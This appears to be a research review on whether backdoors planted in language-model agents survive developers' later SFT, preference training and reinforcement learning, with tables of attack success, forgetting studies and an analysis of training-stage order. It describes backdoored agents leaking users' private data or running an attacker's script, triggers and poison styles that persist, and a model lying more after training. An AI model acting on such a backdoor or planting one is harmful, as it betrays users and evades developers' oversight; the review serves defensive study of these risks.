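Suppose a hypothetical model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of $(3, 4)$. Its backdoor loss is 0.10, so it misbehaves on a triggered input with probability $e^{-0.10}$, or 90.5%. If the gradient on clean data is $(1, -2)$, its dot product with the backdoor gradient is $3 - 8 = -5$. One training step on that data then raises the backdoor loss by 0.05 to 0.15, and the probability falls to 86.1%. If the clean gradient is instead $(1, 0.5)$, the dot product is $3 + 2 = 5$, so the loss falls to 0.05 and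 the probability rises to 95.1%. Either change can happen even if the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, because the two behaviors share weights.

The two terms of the expansion suggest two quantities to measure in a released model:

$$S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_{bd} + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert}.$$

Strength, $S$, is high when the backdoor loss is low. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. Compatibility, $C$, is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. The backdoor gradient's length, $\lVert G_{bd} \rVert$, is 5 in the invented example, so the two clean gradients have compatibilities of −1 and +1.

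The three models from the main experiment had these values before the developer's training began.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, so clean training worked against the backdoor from the first step. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and clean training opposed it least, and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so Zhan and colleagues also made many versions of a single backdoored model, varying either backdoor strength or compatibility while holding the other roughly steady. With compatibility close to zero, attack success after SFT was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. With strength held steady, attack success generally rose with compatibility,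 though not at every step.

These comparisons support both factors but do not separate them cleanly, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. The comparisons also used the earlier, overlapping data, and measured compatibility on the same clean data that the developer then trained on. A real attacker would have to estimate compatibility from other data.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives separate evidence for compatibility, again with backdoors planted by SFT. It compares gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A standard backdoor whose gradient had a similarity of 0.20 to the clean task's fell from 100% success to 70% after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, a sentiment dataset. A backdoor with a trigger chosen to align the gradients more closely stayed at 100%. The approach helped less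 when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their software agents. After SFT, 52% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor on the same data.

The 70% figure fits poorly with a simple reading of the expansion. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so the first clean step should have strengthened that backdoor slightly, but it weakened over the whole of training. One reason may be that the similarity is computed only from gradients for the model's token embeddings, the weights that represent each token on input. Another possible reason is that the expansion describes a single small step. The 7B software agent's strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, or a 99.998% chance of misbehaving, and that loss has to grow by a factor of tens of thousands before the agent reliably stops misbehaving. The gradients at the start give the direction of the first step but very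 little information about where the weights will be 3,000 steps later.

The expansion also covers only the SFT stage. GRPO follows a different gradient, computed from the scores of the model's own rollouts, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim that strength or compatibility predicts what happens during GRPO.

### Weak points of the software-agent experiment

The success rates depend heavily on the data. After the developer's SFT, attack success was 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model in the earlier version of the experiment, compared with 8% and 20% in the later version. When the trigger came first, the 7B model's rate after SFT was 51% in the earlier version and 2% in the later one. Only two complete trajectories among thousands appeared in both the planting data and the developer's data, so exact duplicates probably don't explain the gap, though shared tasks might. A figure like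 20% comes from one combination of data sets and is a poor estimate of what another developer would see.

More clean training also reduced attack success, but the size of the drop depended on the data. Zhan and colleagues continued SFT on the 7B model with the same 5,000 trajectories for another 3,100 updates, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained a model from near the end of that run on 4,871 trajectories it had never seen, which lowered the rate to 2%. A second copy that stayed on the old data was still at 16%, though they followed it for only 800 updates. The new trajectories were also a different kind of data, records of failed attempts at tasks, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the model kept its abilities. The comparison suggests, but cannot prove, that variety in the clean data matters more than repetition.

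The reinforcement learning stage used a hundredth of the SFT learning rate and ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates for SFT. The product of learning rate and number of updates, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, was at least 2,000 times smaller than for SFT. The stage also had little effect on ordinary ability. Out of 300 issues, the 7B model went from solving 20 to 27, the 3B model stayed at 20, and the 30B model fell from 16 to 14. If training barely changes how well an agent does its job, a hidden behavior's survival is weak evidence that it would also survive the long runs companies use in production.

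Planting the backdoor also cut the number of issues the 30B model solved from 101 to 20, and the developer's training did not restore it. A developer who compared the released model with the original would see that something was wrong, although not what. Zhan and colleagues do not report running a clean copy of the 30B model through the same SFT, so it is unclear whether the malicious examples or the trajectories in general caused the drop.

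An attacker might be able to hide such a loss. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, also found that planting a backdoor in coding agents by SFT made them worse at coding. A light round of reinforcement learning then recovered the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of their models outperformed the clean baseline on standard tests, and attack success reached 96.2% in the best case. The attacker in their scenario runs the reinforcement learning and can adjust the reward to favor the backdoor, so the result is a poor guide to what a developer's clean training would do. But it suggests that developers can't count on a drop in benchmark scores to reveal a compromised model.

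### Customer-service and web agents

A much larger share of the backdoor survived in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025, revised through August 2026). The paper used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline by calling tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The backdoor made the agent send the user's private information or instructions to an outside address when the trigger appeared in something the agent read. Half of the τ-Bench training examples and a quarter of the WebArena ones carried the backdoor.

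Boisvert and colleagues then fine-tuned the compromised models on clean data. For τ-Bench, they mixed 70 airline trajectories with varying numbers of general tool-use examples. For WebArena, they used the original training set with the poisoned examples removed. They describe this as a strong defense because it teaches normal behavior in the same situations where the model had learned to misbehave.

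| Clean fine-tuning | Clean examples | Attack success afterward |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, all weights | 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 | Above 90% |
| τ-Bench, small adapter only | 500 or 1,000 | 100% |
| WebArena, all weights | The original set without the poison | 100% |

Task success improved at first, so the developer would have seen the training working.

The contrast with Zhan and colleagues' results, where clean SFT removed at least 80 points of attack success, probably has several causes. The τ-Bench training was far lighter. Even the largest set, 5,000 examples seen twice, amounts to about 310 updates, each at a fiftieth of the learning rate that Zhan and colleagues used. The WebArena run is harder to explain that way, because it used a larger data set and a learning rate at least ten times higher than the τ-Bench training. The heavy planting may have made those backdoors stronger initially,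 which would fit the strength factor, but Boisvert and colleagues did not measure strength. They varied the trigger's length and saw no clear effect on how well the planting worked, but did not test whether length affects survival.

Fine-tuning that teaches the agent something new and conflicting can do much more to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent by SFT, then trained it on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. Across 115 such sequences, the second round of training erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time, even though the first backdoor's attack success rate had started near 100%. In other cases the first backdoor survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new behavior. A developer who tested only for the original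 action would miss that last outcome, because the measured attack success rate would be near zero even though the trigger still works.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning by applying GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench agent that they had trained with 5% poisoned examples. They used 200 clean retail tasks and scored each attempt only on whether the agent completed the task.

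| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The reinforcement learning clearly had an effect, which makes this a better test in one respect than the software-agent experiment. Task success rose by about ten points, several times the margin of error, and the backdoor remained. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to a reward that never penalizes the hidden behavior. But GRPO started from the poisoned model with no clean SFT in between, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning does to a backdoor that SFT has already weakened.

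This rate is also close enough to 100% to hide real weakening. If reinforcement learning lowered the log-odds of misbehaving by 1, a rate of 99.7% would fall only to 99.2%, while a rate of 20% would fall to about 8%. The software-agent results are more sensitive to weakening because their rates before reinforcement learning were in the range where a modest shift is visible, but their reinforcement learning was too mild to be a demanding test. Boisvert and colleagues used more effective training but had a less sensitive measurement. Neither experiment tested whether a partly eroded backdoor survives reinforcement learning that substantially improves the agent.

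The same paper describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor without supplying weights or data. Many developers let a strong model explore websites or tools and then train a smaller model on the records. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in the pages and tool outputs that the strong model would read, so some of the records showed it leaking information. After training on these records, the smaller model leaked information on 100% of triggered τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of triggered WebArena tasks. Before this training, it had obeyed the same hidden instructions 17% and 41% of the time, respectively. The researchers did not test these particular models after any later training.

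### Agents built from poisoned pretraining data

A backdoor planted through poisoned web text has to survive every stage of the developer's training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. (They are a different team from the Hu and colleagues who trained models on documents about reward hacking.) They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through SFT, then DPO on harmlessness preferences, then GRPO on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. The planted behavior was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

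They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could turn up in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use. The agent answered each of about 1,000 triggered prompts 32 times, and they counted a prompt as a success if any answer contained the malicious command. The last column of the table gives the share of individual answers that contained it. All figures are averages over three training runs.

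| Trigger | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Single answers after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

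Counting a success in any of 32 tries makes sense for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, since one success can be enough to compromise a machine. But it makes these figures hard to compare with the software-agent ones, which rest on a single try. In a single try, the 4B model ran the command about half the time with the path trigger and about one time in 55 with the rare string. The rare string apparently worked fairly often on a few prompts and in a few training runs, and hardly at all elsewhere. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, the command would have run at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%.

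Clean models trained in the same way never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to versions of the tasks without the trigger. They also scored about as well as the clean models on tests of general ability, whereas the 30B software agent lost some general ability.

Unlike in the software-agent experiment, attack success rose during clean SFT. Before SFT, the model had not learned the conversation format Hu and colleagues used to test it, so it rarely produced a usable command. SFT taught it the format, which revealed the association learned in pretraining. Without a meaningful rate from before SFT, nobody can say how much of the backdoor SFT erased. The later stages allow a fair comparison, and DPO, which targeted harmful conversation, changed the rates by about a point or less.

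GRPO reduced the backdoors' success rates by a small but fairly consistent amount. Hu and colleagues describe a modest reduction in some cases, which is accurate in absolute terms, but some relative drops were larger. With the rare-string trigger, the 4B model lost about a quarter of its remaining success rate during GRPO, and the smaller models lost more than 40% of theirs. In a separate single run with a 1.7B model and a smaller corpus, GRPO cut the rate from 29.4% to 20.8%. Only the 4B model with the path trigger showed no loss. Results varied widely between training runs (the 1.7B model with the path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% after GRPO), so the size of each drop is uncertain, but nearly all the changes were decreases. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate forty times higher for GRPO than Zhan and colleagues did, and their agents improved considerably at command-line tasks during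 it. Reinforcement learning strong enough to change an agent's skills may therefore reduce a weak backdoor's success rate somewhat, even when the trigger never appears.

How the poison was written mattered more than any later stage of training. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, and others stated the association as a fact in ordinary prose. With the path trigger, the 4B model reached 92.7% after GRPO when the poison was prose and 3.2% when it was conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, whereas nothing in the later training contradicts a belief. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the conversation-style poison may have taught the behavior less well in the first place. The finding also complicates comparison with the earlier pretraining study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues,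 who wrote their poison as conversations and still got gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt after SFT and DPO.

In the pretraining experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But the software agents showed no such trend, and the larger models in the pretraining experiment may have kept more because they learned the association better, not because they retained it longer.

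The backdoor worked after post-training only when the training data contained enough poisoned documents. With the rare string as the trigger, a 4B model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents, a tenth of the main dose, ran the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts after GRPO. With 2,500 documents it did so on 1.4% of prompts, and on none without the trigger. These are single runs, and the higher rate at the lower dose is almost certainly noise. With 250 documents, no model of any size ran the command after SFT or any later stage. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, but it went through no post-training, and running a particular command is harder to learn.

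## Why later reinforcement learning overwrites little

Clean reinforcement learning did little to remove backdoors from agents, and it also usually does less damage to ordinary abilities than SFT does. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and SFT usually causes more of it. The experiments that show this measure skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about implanted behaviors, but they compare the two kinds of training on more equal terms than the backdoor studies do.

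### How much each method forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

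A model that has learned nothing new has usually forgotten nothing, so GRPO and SFT can be compared fairly only at equal accuracy on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best trade-off each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on old benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' old benchmark scores hardly moved, while the SFT models' scores fell. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

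The best predictor of forgetting, regardless of the training method, was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

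A made-up example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half of the time, gives correct answer A 30% of the time and gives correct answer B 20% of the time. If it keeps only its correct attempts, it ends up giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, at a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from where it began. SFT on examples that all use B would take it to B every time, at a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved more than twice as far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest of the always-correct models. (KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and the proof uses the opposite order from the one that best predicted forgetting. In the toy experiment the two orders predicted it about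 equally well.)

SFT can also stay close to the model's existing behavior if its examples are chosen well. In the toy experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to that behavior caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The SFT examples were correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives the results for their two largest models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop on the other tasks, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

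| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

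Chen and colleagues then removed features of GRPO to see which one limited forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except when the Llama models learned instruction following. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare attempts within a group, learned less but still forgot little in most cases. Training on the model's own current output mattered most. SFT caused mild forgetting or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, but still caused a lot when the model had written the answers only before training.

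A toy model by Chen and colleagues shows that SFT can also forget less than reinforcement learning. It represents a model's answers as a bell curve on a line, with one peak for existing knowledge and another for the new task. A model with a single curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. After gaining 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under simulated SFT and 0.70 under simulated reinforcement learning. SFT lost less because it stretches the curve to cover both peaks, whereas reinforcement learning moves it. With two curves, reinforcement learning moved the spare curve and left the old one largely alone, while SFT reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. When the new peak was farther from the spare curve, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble the two-curve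 case.

### Disputes about the cause and the size of the effect

Later studies also mostly find that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but they cast doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When their smallest Qwen model trained on its own earlier answers to the knowledge questions, the KL divergence was 3.0 and the model lost 14 points elsewhere. When it learned Countdown through GRPO, the divergence was 34.9 and it lost less than one point. Divergences on different tasks may not be on the same scale, but the contrast is large.

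*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment with the same problem. Two models ended up almost equally far from the starting model, by a different measure of distance, but the one trained by SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance and the one trained on its own output retained 95%. A third model, trained with a light round of reinforcement learning, ended up about as far away and lost almost none of its earlier performance.

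Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on for chemistry questions. After training on science questions, the SFT model still used 52% of those heads and the reinforcement learning model 68%, even though the reinforcement learning model's output had moved further in KL divergence. They describe the reinforcement learning as starting from the SFT model, which would mean that it restored some of what SFT had disrupted. But their training curves start both models from the original network, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning repaired the damage or avoided it. If it can repair such damage, a behavior that SFT had suppressed might partly return during reinforcement learning, but they did not test this and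 studied only one small model.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest counter-evidence in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier studies made forgetting look mild because they used very narrow tasks or old datasets that may have been in the model's pretraining data. They trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

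| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

Reinforcement learning caused roughly half as much forgetting as SFT, which is still substantial. This result bears more directly on behaviors taught by reward than the other forgetting studies do, because each skill was taught by reinforcement learning and then went through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The skills had no trigger, and the tasks were varied enough to change the model in different ways.

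Luo and colleagues propose CPO, a method that records which weights changed most during each task and penalizes changing them later. A developer who used it to preserve earlier skills might also preserve whatever the model learned from a compromised task, though nobody has tested this.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models forgot little when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, but removing any one of several parts of the method, such as the large pretrained model, brought the forgetting back. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep what it learned earlier.

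### Three conditions for removing a behavior

The experiments measure how much reinforcement learning changes a model overall. The formula for its updates shows when it puts direct pressure on a particular behavior. The algorithms described here all use versions of the policy gradient, which Lambert derives in his textbook. For one prompt $x$ and $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$, it is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

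Each attempt contributes to the update the change in weights that would make that attempt more likely, multiplied by its advantage $A_i$. Prompts outside the training set and answers the model never tried contribute nothing.

To see what this does to a behavior, treat each attempt as a weighted coin toss that either shows the behavior or does not. Let $f$ be the share of the group's attempts that show it, $\bar r_1$ their average score, $\bar r_0$ the average score of the rest, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so most of the terms cancel. The push on the log-odds of the behavior is then

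$$\frac{f\,(1-f)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{\sigma}.$$

A negative push makes the behavior rarer. Each factor in the numerator corresponds to a condition that must hold for reinforcement learning to remove the behavior directly:

1. The behavior must appear in the rollouts, or $f$ is zero.
2. It must vary among the rollouts being compared, or $1-f$ is zero.
3. It must lower the score, or $\bar r_1 - \bar r_0$ is zero or positive.

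The table works through some invented groups of eight attempts.

| Attempts with the behavior | Average score with it | Average score without it | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | None | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 |

A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in training belongs in the top row. GRPO alone could not train a small Qwen model to stop following hints, and that case was close to the second row because nearly every attempt followed the hint. In the third row, chance differences in score will strengthen the behavior in some groups and weaken it in others, and these effects mostly cancel out over many groups. Reward hacking belongs in the last row, where training strengthens the behavior.

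Two sums illustrate how easily a behavior can escape, both with invented rates. Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in a million, and a developer trains on 100,000 different prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

There is about a 90% chance that the training never includes the trigger, and repeating the same prompts does not change that. Even when the trigger does occur, a strong backdoor may produce the behavior in every attempt. If it works 99.7% of the time, as one did in the customer-service agents, all eight attempts at a triggered prompt will show the behavior about 98% of the time, leaving GRPO no attempt without the behavior to compare them with.

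Now suppose a behavior needs no trigger and appears in 1% of rollouts. The chance that a group of eight contains it at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{8} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. The other 92% of groups put no direct pressure on it. Even if the behavior always fails and every other attempt succeeds, the average push per group is about −0.026, compared with about −0.46 for a behavior that appears half of the time. The pressure therefore fades as the behavior becomes rarer, and reinforcement learning can reduce a behavior quickly at first but leave a small remainder. Larger groups help. With 64 attempts, the number Rojas Nunez and colleagues used, 47% of groups would contain the behavior.

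These conditions don't apply to SFT, which changes the model wherever the model's answers differ from the examples, even if only in wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that SFT on entirely correct examples can disrupt earlier abilities because it also fits the examples' style. Reinforcement learning avoids this when the reward doesn't depend on style.

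### Indirect pressure and longer training

A behavior that fails all three conditions can still change through shared weights, as Zhan and colleagues' expansion showed for SFT. By the same reasoning, a small update from clean reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen a backdoor that the training never triggers. Such weakening may be why some of the pretraining backdoors faded. *Simple Recipe Works* suggests that in a very large network most updates barely affect earlier knowledge, because the weights can move in so many directions.

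Luo and colleagues prove that training on a new task can change the average score on an earlier task by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, if scores range from 0 to 1. $K$ is the KL divergence between the old and new models over whole answers to the earlier task's prompts. The same limit applies to a backdoor if triggered prompts count as the earlier task and the planted behavior scores 1. With $K = 0.02$, the attack success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. But a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure $K$. The usual KL penalty does not limit $K$, because it compares answers only on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty consistently slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now switch it off.

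Another reason for caution is that companies can run reinforcement learning for far longer than Chen and colleagues, who trained for two passes over about 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. With 10 million different prompts, the one-in-a-million trigger would turn up about ten times, although an odd string invented by an attacker might never occur. Small side effects could also add up over many stages, as they did over Luo and colleagues' five tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether their result holds for the largest models, but larger models may keep more of their earlier training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), they lost less of it than smaller ones when fine-tuning with developers' typical settings moved them away from their starting point.

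A general skill may also not behave like a backdoor. A model learns to reason about everyday situations from an enormous range of text, and many later tasks use that skill. A backdoor may depend on a few hundred examples and a single cue. It could be more fragile because it was learned from less data, or it could last longer because later tasks don't use the weights that encode it. The forgetting studies don't show which is true. They give a reason to expect less disturbance from reinforcement learning than from SFT, but the direct evidence comes from the agent experiments, and there are few of them.

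### Wanted behaviors under later training

The same reasoning applies to behaviors that a developer wants to keep, such as refusing harmful requests. If later reinforcement learning consists of mathematics problems, refusals rarely appear in the rollouts, so training has little direct effect on them. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on tasks that included two safety datasets and found little on average after GRPO. They also tested general conversation by having a judge compare the models' answers with GPT-4's. Llama 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training and 42.0% after learning Countdown through GRPO, but none after learning it through SFT.

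In other results, earlier behaviors weakened after later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuning on school mathematics moved a model further from its starting point. Khursheed and colleagues trained one of their constitution-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks not designed to reward cheating, and it lied more often afterward on MASK, a test of honesty. The later reinforcement learning also often eroded a pro-America preference in the models they had trained to have a particular character. These look like side effects that spread through shared weights, though a change on a single test could have other causes.

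Earlier safety training can protect a model by keeping bad behavior out of its rollouts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares safety-trained chat models with base models that lacked this training, under the same GRPO setup. In one environment, larger chat models resisted learning harmful behavior because of their safety training, not their size. But the protection depended on the environment's design, and in some environments safety training had the opposite effect.

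Wanted behaviors are also more exposed to later training than hidden ones. An attacker can choose a trigger that training will never contain, but honesty matters in ordinary tasks, so it often appears in rollouts. If some attempts are honest, others are not, and honesty lowers the score, all three conditions hold and training will remove it. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small artificial networks learned to follow a rule of conduct and then received training that favored breaking it. Their probability of breaking the rule rose from below 1% to more than 99% within five exposures to each situation, but it stayed at or below 0.01% when the researchers kept replaying all of the earlier training data. Continued reward for following the constitution protected Khursheed and colleagues' language models far less, perhaps because it came on different prompts from the ones that rewarded harm.

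## How the order of environment suites changes what an attacker needs

SFT and preference training can weaken a backdoor far more than task reinforcement learning does, so the harm from a compromised environment suite depends on which training stages follow it. Developers choose the order mainly for speed and benchmark scores, and several have published the order they use.

### How developers order their suites

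NVIDIA has tried training on tasks both in sequence and mixed together. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took two Qwen3 models through SFT and then five reinforcement learning stages, each with one kind of task. The stages went from general to specialized so that generic habits would not overwrite specialized skills. Grouping similar tasks also saves computing time, because their answers are similar in length and take about as long to check.

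In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order for the next model. They put instruction following first and moved preference training to the middle, because instruction training could lower scores on human preference tests, while preference training hardly affected instruction following. In the earlier model, preference training had lowered one of the instruction scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model.

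For its main Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA replaced separate stages with training on all kinds of task at once, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Every update then reflects every kind of task, which helps keep the model from getting worse at any of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one exception, software engineering, which got its own stage after the mixture because its long, slow rollouts would have delayed training on the other tasks. For the largest model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers every suite, from mathematics and terminal use to safety.

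The Chinese company Z.ai combined the two approaches. According to *GLM-5* (2026), it first trained on a mix of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning with tools in roughly equal shares, then on agent tasks, and then on the quality and style of ordinary conversation. Outside annotation companies helped build some of the mathematics, science and tool-use problems. Developers of smaller models also differ in when they train conversation. Zyphra trained ZAYA1-8B in four stages, ending with chat and instructions, according to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA trained a model for local use on preferences first and agent tasks afterward, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

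| Model | Main stages after SFT, in order |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Preferences, instructions, mathematics, programming, software engineering |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Instructions, a mixture with tool use, distillation, preferences with some safety data, long documents, programming, software engineering |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mixture of suites, software engineering, preferences |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Preferences, then tool use and software engineering |
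| GLM-5 | Reasoning mixture, agent tasks, conversation, distillation |
| ZAYA1-8B | Three reasoning stages, then chat and instructions |

Other developers train specialists separately and then combine them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek did this for its latest models, replacing the previous generation's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from the specialists. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, one in science and mathematics, one in agentic coding and tool use, and one in helpfulness and safety.

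### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

Learning one suite after another can cost a model some of its earlier skills, so several developers add a stage to recover them. They use on-policy distillation, which differs from the distillation in the sleeper-agent experiments. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and another model, the teacher, scores each token. Yang and colleagues give the token $y_t$, which follows the text $s_t$, the advantage

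$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

A token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

The teacher can be an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls "a memory of a previous training stage." Z.ai distills at the end of GLM-5's training, using the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and prompts from the tasks each teacher trained on. Yang and colleagues distill partway through training, and for each task category they choose the checkpoint with the best validation score as the teacher. Their mathematics teacher was the model after SFT, before any reinforcement learning.

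This kind of distillation stage copies unwanted behaviors as readily as skills. Suppose a distillation prompt contains a backdoor's trigger and the response either shows the planted behavior or doesn't. The table gives the advantages for two invented cases.

| Teacher | Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Advantage when the student shows the behavior | Advantage when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
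| Checkpoint from after the compromised suite | 90% | 10% | +2.20 | −2.20 |
| Checkpoint from before the compromised suite | 0.1% | 90% | −6.80 | +2.30 |

In the upper row, later suites have reduced the behavior to 10% in the student, and distillation raises it back toward 90%. In the lower row, distillation lowers it toward zero. If the trigger never occurs in the distillation prompts, distillation has neither effect, and the student keeps whatever is left of the backdoor.

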